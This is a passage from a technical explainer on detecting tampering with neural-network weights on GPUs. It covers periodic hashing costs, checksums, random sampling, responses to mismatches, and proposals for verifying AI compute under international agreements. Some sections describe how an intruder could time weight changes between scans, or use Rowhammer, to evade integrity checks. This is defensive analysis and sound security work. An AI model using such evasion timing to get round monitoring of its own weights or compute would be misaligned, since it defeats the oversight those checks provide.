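These are averages over several programs, and only the second row is for neural networks. Detection rates for the networks ranged from 89% for ResNet-50 to 100% for AlexNet and SqueezeNet. Very short kernels caused most of the errors, because the counters can be read only at a limited rate. One sorting program had a false alarm rate of 25%.

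The method can't replace a hash check. It could detect the toy network's missing Add kernel, but not the altered weights of 4, 2, 4 and 4 or the wrong sensor readings, because these need exactly as many multiplications and memory reads as the correct values. It succeeds against Rowhammer by detecting the attacker's rapid memory accesses, so it would probably miss a bit that flipped before monitoring began. It also assumes that the attacker can't tamper with the host program or the counters.

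The hardware-assisted version, ShadowScope+, adds counters to each of the GPU's multiprocessors and a circuit that compares them with the reference. Almusaddar and colleagues only simulated it, on a model of the much older GTX 480, where it slowed programs by 4.6% on average, ranging from 0.4% for a sorting program to 9.2% for CifarNet. Attacks clearly changed the signals, and ShadowScope+ detected skipped layers in two networks. The researchers didn't report its detection or false alarm rates, so the 4.6% figure shouldn't be combined with the detection rates in the table.

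### Records between countries that distrust each other

Mittelsteadt's arms-control proposal relied on hashing the code stored in a weapon. Later proposals try to establish what a whole data centre has computed. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that firmware on AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory that inspectors could retrieve later. The chips' owner would keep enough information about each training run to show the inspectors how it had produced those weights.

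In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that inspectors have to confirm both that the computations a country declares took place as described and that the country isn't running others in secret. A chained record helps with the declared computations, but it can't reveal an undeclared one on an accelerator that has no recorder.

They therefore propose six layers of verification, each meant to provide substantial evidence even if others fail:

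- security features built into the chips, which could log what each chip does
- network taps, which copy the data passing between chips
- sensors for quantities such as power use, which help inspectors check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Features built into a chip would give the clearest view of its activity, but a country relying on them would have to trust a rival's suppliers. Taps and sensors could be added to existing chips. Baker and colleagues expect that countries could evade all the technical layers until much more research is done. One unsolved problem is how to confirm from the traffic between chips that a cluster ran only the declared work.

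In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya moves the hashing outside the accelerator. He argues that rival countries can't prove to each other that an advanced chip is free of trojans. He cites researchers who made a trojan by altering only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

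In his design, a group of perhaps a few hundred accelerators can communicate with the outside only through cables that the inspectors have tapped. The tap hashes everything that passes, without interpreting it, and sends only the digests to the inspecting country. The inspected country keeps the data and receives a copy of the digests, which it recomputes to make sure the tap isn't leaking secrets.

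The inspecting country later picks some digests at random, and the inspected country must supply the matching data to an isolated room in its own data centre. The room contains at least three computers, one trusted by each country and one by a third party. Each checks the data against the digests and has the declared computation rerun, and a result leaves the room only if all three agree. A computer that reruns the computation receives the input but not the expected output, so it can't simply return that output.

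The tap records the data entering and leaving the group of accelerators, but not which kernels run inside. If the toy network ran there and the host skipped Add, the tap would record readings of 3 and 1 going in and "go" coming out. Only repeating the computation would show that the answer should have been "stop".

The three computers have to agree exactly, so rounding is a problem here too. Cankaya addresses this by recording what determines the order of addition: the type of chip, the software, the way the model is divided among chips, and the number of requests in each batch. A different machine can then reproduce the original rounding. He reports doing this for the small language model Qwen3 4B, with a program he hasn't yet tried to optimize.

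To rule out hidden work, inspectors could fill all the accelerators' spare memory with random data and ask for pieces of it under a time limit. An accelerator that deleted some of the data to make room for a secret model would fail to answer in time. The accelerators would also need shielding or jamming so nobody could send results past the tap by radio or through the power lines.

Nobody has built the whole system, and its parts are at very different stages:

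| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | commercial products, including 60 devices at the Frankfurt stock exchange | a tap that hashes traffic and that rival countries have tested against attack |
| Removing hidden signals from network traffic | a working prototype on a programmable switch | a simpler version fixed in hardware |
| Exact repetition of a computation | a demonstration on Qwen3 4B | an efficient program |
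| Filling and testing memory | early experiments | a way to tell one server's memory from another's over the network |
| The isolated room | simpler systems for inspecting nuclear warheads | a version that can run AI models |

Cankaya's target is for the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. He presents the draft partly to find out what experts think is wrong with it.

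## How often to check: cost, delay and missed changes

An owner who runs a model on an ordinary GPU can't add a circuit that checks every read, so owners usually hash the weights at intervals instead. Hashing more often finds a change sooner but takes up more of the GPU's time.

### The cost of a scan and the wait for the next one

If the weights take up S bytes and the GPU hashes R bytes per second, a full scan takes S/R seconds. If a scan starts every T seconds and the GPU does nothing else while it hashes, the share of its time that goes to hashing is

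share = S/(RT).

Suppose a model has S = 70 gigabytes of weights, the GPU hashes R = 1 terabyte per second, and a scan starts every T = 10 seconds. Each scan takes 70 milliseconds, which is 0.7% of the time. If somebody alters a weight at a random moment, a scan reaches it about 5 seconds later on average. With a single digest for the whole model, the scan also has to finish before the mismatch appears, so the average delay is T/2 + S/(2R), or 5.035 seconds. A service that answers 100 requests a second would send about 500 answers in that time. Halving the interval roughly halves the delay and doubles the share of time spent scanning.

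A rate of 1 terabyte per second is probably too optimistic for many GPUs. Spoczynski and Melara claim an even faster rate, less than a millisecond per gigabyte, reasoning that memory bandwidth sets the limit. They count only about 64 operations for each 64-byte block in SHA-256, but 64 is the number of rounds, and each round takes many instructions.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured the speed of the hash function BLAKE3 on an NVIDIA A100. It reached only 12% of the card's measured copying bandwidth of about 1.36 terabytes per second, which is roughly 0.163 terabytes per second, or 6 milliseconds per gigabyte. The GPU couldn't issue the hash's instructions fast enough to keep up with its memory.

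A newer GPU has much faster memory. NVIDIA lists its Rubin GPU with 288 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second. Here is the same 70-gigabyte model at all three rates:

| Hash rate | Time per scan | Share of time, scanning every 10 s | Interval that keeps the share at 0.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB/s (assumed) | 70 ms | 0.7% | 10 s |
| 0.163 TB/s (BLAKE3 on an A100) | 429 ms | 4.3% | 61 s |
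| 19.2 TB/s (all of a Rubin GPU's bandwidth) | 3.6 ms | 0.04% | 0.5 s |

The last row is a limit that no hash on that GPU could beat, and a real hash would probably be much slower. *Over the Memory Wall, Into the Instruction Wall* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's GH200 has 13.4 times the memory bandwidth of the much smaller L4 but can issue only 2.5 times as many instructions per second. Larger memories also hold larger models. At the A100's hash rate, scanning all 288 gigabytes would take 1.8 seconds, or 18% of a 10-second interval.

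Hashing on the host's processor is too slow for frequent checks. Gan and Ghodsi needed up to 26 seconds to hash an 8.6-gigabyte model that way.

When a model runs on several chips, S is the number of bytes on each chip. The A100 that Xia and colleagues measured has 40 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need at least two. If each chip hashed half the weights in parallel, the scan would take 215 milliseconds and use 2.1% of the time.

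### Hashing the weights for every token

Hashing all of an ordinary language model's weights for every token it generates roughly doubles the memory traffic if the hash is a separate step. The GPU already reads nearly all the weights, 70 gigabytes here, to generate each token, and the hash reads them again.

Princeton's *Getting Memory-bound Kernels to Speed-of-Light* explains that a kernel that spends most of its time on memory access can run only as fast as it moves bytes. On the Rubin GPU, reading the weights takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, which allows up to 274 tokens per second for one user. Reading them a second time for hashing would cut this to 137, even if the hash could keep up with the memory. At the A100's measured rates, reading takes 51 milliseconds and hashing takes 429, so reading and then hashing would make generation more than nine times slower.

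The GPU can avoid the second read by checking the weights while it multiplies by them. This saves memory traffic, but the GPU still has to run the extra instructions, so a full cryptographic hash would still be slow. A checksum built into the multiplication takes much less computation.

In the toy network, the stop weights are 5 and 2 and the go weights are 3 and 4. At compile time, the owner adds them up by sensor, which gives 8 and 6. For sensor readings of 3 and 1, the two scores should add up to 8×3 + 6×1 = 30. The stop score is 17 and the go score is 13, so the check passes. If somebody changes the 5 to a 4, the scores add up to 27 and the check fails.

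However, the weights 4, 2, 4 and 4 give scores of 14 and 16, which also add up to 30. Secret multipliers make such a change harder to hide. If the owner counts the go weights three times, both stored sums become 14 and the expected total is 56. The approved scores give 17 + 3×13 = 56, while the altered ones give 14 + 3×16 = 62. An attacker who doesn't know the multipliers can't reliably choose changes that cancel out.

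For a matrix with thousands of rows, the stored sums add only one row, so they need very little extra memory traffic. The check can miss an altered weight when the weight's input is zero, but the weight then has no effect on the answer. With floating-point weights, the check has to allow a small difference for rounding.

*Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes tests of this kind of checksum on an NVIDIA H100 with whole-number arithmetic, which makes the comparison exact. One scheme keeps only the remainder after dividing by 239. A single flipped bit changes a result by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 239, so the remainder always changes. However, an attacker could add 239 to a result without changing the remainder.

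The stored sums must come from the approved weights. The checksum in *Not All Errors Are Equal* instead adds up the inputs and multiplies the total by the weights currently in memory. Altered weights change this checksum and the result it is compared with by the same amount, so the check can detect faulty arithmetic but not earlier tampering with the weights.

### Latency, memory and energy

The share S/(RT) measures how much throughput the GPU loses, but not how long any one user waits. A scan that uses 4.3% of the time may pause every answer in progress for 429 milliseconds.

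The owner can avoid long pauses by dividing the scan into slices. For example, the GPU could hash 70 megabytes every 10 milliseconds and finish the model in 10 seconds. At the A100's rate, each slice takes about 0.4 milliseconds, which is too short for users to notice. The total computation and the average delay before detecting a change stay about the same.

Latency increases much more if the service holds each answer until the next full scan has passed. This prevents answers from going out while the weights are altered, provided the change is still there when the scan reaches it. It also adds about 5 seconds to the average answer, which might be acceptable for overnight document processing but not for a conversation.

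Each slice needs its own reference digest, which takes up memory. With one 32-byte digest for every 8,192 bytes of weights, the digests for 70 gigabytes of weights take up 273 megabytes. Using 1-megabyte blocks reduces this to about 2 megabytes, but a mismatch then locates the change less precisely.

Hashing also uses energy. If a GPU draws 300 watts while it hashes, a 429-millisecond scan uses about 129 joules. A scan every 10 seconds would therefore use an average of about 13 watts. Designers sometimes multiply a task's energy by its duration to get the energy-delay product, which penalises circuits that save energy by working slowly. Qi and colleagues report that SILK's overhead on this measure was 28 to 69% lower than that of a design with separate MACs when both used DDR memory. The reduction was at most 37% with HBM2, and SILK's checking circuits took up 28% more area.

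### Checking a random part of the weights

Instead of scanning everything at intervals, the GPU can check a small part of the weights with each request. Suppose it chooses a fresh random fraction p each time, and an attacker has altered one block and left it altered. Each check misses that block with probability 1 − p, so the chance that m checks all miss it is

(1 − p)^m.

With p = 1%, the chance of a miss after n requests is 0.99^n, which is 36.6% after 100 requests and first falls below 5% after 299. If the attacker has altered ten blocks in different places, about 30 requests are enough to bring it below 5%.

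Reading the blocks in a fixed order finds a lasting change faster than choosing them at random. If each request checks the next 1%, the scan covers the whole model in 100 requests and finds the altered block after about 50 on average. Random choice takes 100 requests on average and has no maximum. At ten requests a second, both methods hash as many bytes as a full scan every 10 seconds.

If the GPU picks blocks at random, an attacker can't tell which ones it will check next. With a fixed order, an intruder can alter a block just after the GPU has checked it and know that the change will go undetected for the next 99 requests. Checking all the blocks in a shuffled order is a compromise. It covers every block in each round, but an intruder who sees which blocks the GPU has read knows that changes to them will go undetected until the next round begins. For both random methods, a verifier outside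 the host's control should make the random choices, because an intruder who can predict them gains the same advantage as with a fixed order.

Random sampling improves with repetition only because each sample is new. LM-Fix runs the same test text through a language model every time, so repeating it would miss the same bit flips. For an 8-bit version of LLaMA 3.2 with 3 billion weights, Tahmasivand and colleagues found that a 10-token text detected 68.4% of single bit flips and added 0.5% to the running time, while a 200-token text detected 97.1% and added 2.2%. Running the longer text after every fourth answer would add about as much running time as running the short one after every answer, and it would detect far more flips, but the model might send out up to three altered answers before the check.

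The first Rowhammer attack on a GPU took about 30 hours per memory bank, which the researchers who ran it spent searching for bits they could flip. Tahmasivand and colleagues also argue from this figure that longer intervals between checks are safe against Rowhammer. But an attacker can finish the search before the victim's model is in memory, so 30 hours is a poor guide to how often the owner should check.

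### Changes that an attacker reverses

The calculations so far assume that the altered weights stay altered. If scans of the toy network start at 0, 10 and 20 seconds, an intruder can change the weights to 4, 2, 4 and 4 at 1 second and restore them at 9 seconds. The vehicle may receive wrong answers for those 8 seconds, but every digest matches its reference. The intruder can repeat this after each scan without causing an alarm. A stronger hash function doesn't help, because the weights are correct whenever the GPU hashes them.

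An unpredictable schedule makes this risky. Suppose the verifier has a 1 in 10 chance of starting a scan each second. Scans still average one every 10 seconds, but a change that lasts 8 seconds now has only a 0.9^8 = 43% chance of escaping detection. The chance of escaping five times in a row is 1.5%. Adding a few seconds of random delay to a fixed schedule is weaker, because if scans are always at least 7 seconds apart, the intruder can still safely use the 7 seconds after each scan.

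Random timing doesn't help much against very short changes. If an intruder alters the weights for a tenth of a second, random scans that run every 10 seconds on average have only about a 1% chance of catching the change. An intruder may also notice that a scan has begun, perhaps because the GPU slows down, and restore the weights before the scan reaches them. A scan that pauses all other programs on the GPU makes this harder.

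This attack requires free write access to memory. Rowhammer usually flips a particular bit in only one direction, so an attacker who relies on it may be unable to restore the original weight. Periodic scans are therefore better at detecting Rowhammer than an intruder who controls the GPU's memory. Against that intruder, the owner needs a check at the moment of use or a lock that prevents writing.

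### What a mismatch can mean

A mismatch gives no reason for the change. To find the cause, an investigator has to compare the altered bytes with a clean copy:

| Possible cause | What the altered bytes may look like | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | a few weights changed in ways that do a lot of damage | access records, and whether other machines have the same change |
| Memory fault | one or two flipped bits on one card | the card's error log, and whether the same address fails again |
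| Software error | long runs of zeros, or data in the wrong place | whether loading the model again with the same software repeats the error |
| Unrecorded update | small changes throughout many layers, on many machines | deployment records and the digests of other signed versions |

These signs aren't conclusive, since a single bit flipped by Rowhammer can look exactly like a memory fault. Rounding alone can also cause a mismatch in recomputed data. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* confirmed this for the attention cache with 210 runs without injected faults.

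The probability that an attack caused a mismatch also depends on how common each cause is. Suppose that over ten years, a large fleet of GPUs has 1,000 mismatches with innocent causes and 5 caused by attacks. If the scans detect all of them, the chance that an attack caused any given alarm is 5 in 1,005.

Further evidence can change this quickly. Suppose the error logs and update records explain 900 of the innocent mismatches and none of the attacks. Suppose also that the other 100 are single flipped bits in 16-bit weights, equally likely to be in any position, while the attackers always flip the top exponent bit because it does the most damage:

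| Evidence | Innocent cases that fit | Attacks that fit | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A digest doesn't match | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| The logs and records don't explain it | 100 | 5 | 4.8% |
| The altered bit is a weight's top exponent bit | about 6 | 5 | about 44% |

The same alarm would be more worrying on a GPU shared with strangers, where attacks may be more common, or on one with ECC, which corrects most accidental flips. An attacker who knows how the owner investigates could flip less suspicious bits, although flipping those usually does less damage.

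Even a 0.5% chance of an attack can justify taking one GPU out of service for a few minutes, but it wouldn't justify shutting down the whole fleet or accusing a customer.

### Responding to a mismatch

Rechecking is the easiest response to a mismatch. If the second digest matches, a temporary fault in the chip's caches or in the hashing may have caused the mismatch. But an intruder may have restored the weights between checks, so the owner should keep a record of the first result.

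Reloading the weights from a verified copy usually gets the service running again quickly. Even in NVIDIA's confidential mode, copying 70 gigabytes to the GPU would take about 7 seconds. The new copy also needs a hash check. But reloading doesn't remove an intruder or repair faulty memory, and it overwrites the altered bytes that could have revealed the cause.

LM-Fix is designed to repair a model without fully reloading it. After a mismatch, it clears the cache and repeats its test. If the test fails again, it finds the affected layers and uses stored reference data to calculate the original weights. It can repair up to 50 weights per layer, and Tahmasivand and colleagues report that this is more than 100 times as fast as reloading the model. The reference data takes up 1.9 to 5% as much memory as the model, or 1.3 to 3.5 gigabytes for a 70-gigabyte model. After the repair, LM-Fix processes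 the user's prompt again and alerts an administrator if the bit flips persist. It treats attacks and accidents alike, which is reasonable for restoring service, but an owner who wants to investigate would need to save the altered weights before the repair.

Halting prevents further wrong answers but also gives an attacker an easy way to stop the service. In a data centre, the owner can limit the harm by sending the halted GPU's requests to other GPUs. A moving vehicle can't simply turn off its neural network, so it needs a separate controller that can bring it to a safe stop.

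An example command from Spoczynski and Melara sets a 30-second checking interval and sends alerts to a web address. An altered model would run for about 15 seconds on average before the alert, and would then keep running until somebody responded, because an alert alone doesn't stop it.

For a fleet with spare GPUs, the best order is probably to stop sending requests to the affected GPU, save the altered blocks and the logs, recheck the weights, and then reload them. With a separate digest for each block, the owner can save a few megabytes instead of 70 gigabytes. If the mismatch returns after reloading, moving the model to another GPU helps show whether the first one is faulty.

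The owner also has to decide what to do about answers that users have already received. At 100 requests a second and one scan every 10 seconds, the service may have sent about 1,000 answers since the last successful scan. If it keeps the inputs and records when it sent each answer, the owner can rerun those requests on a verified copy of the model and correct any wrong answers.
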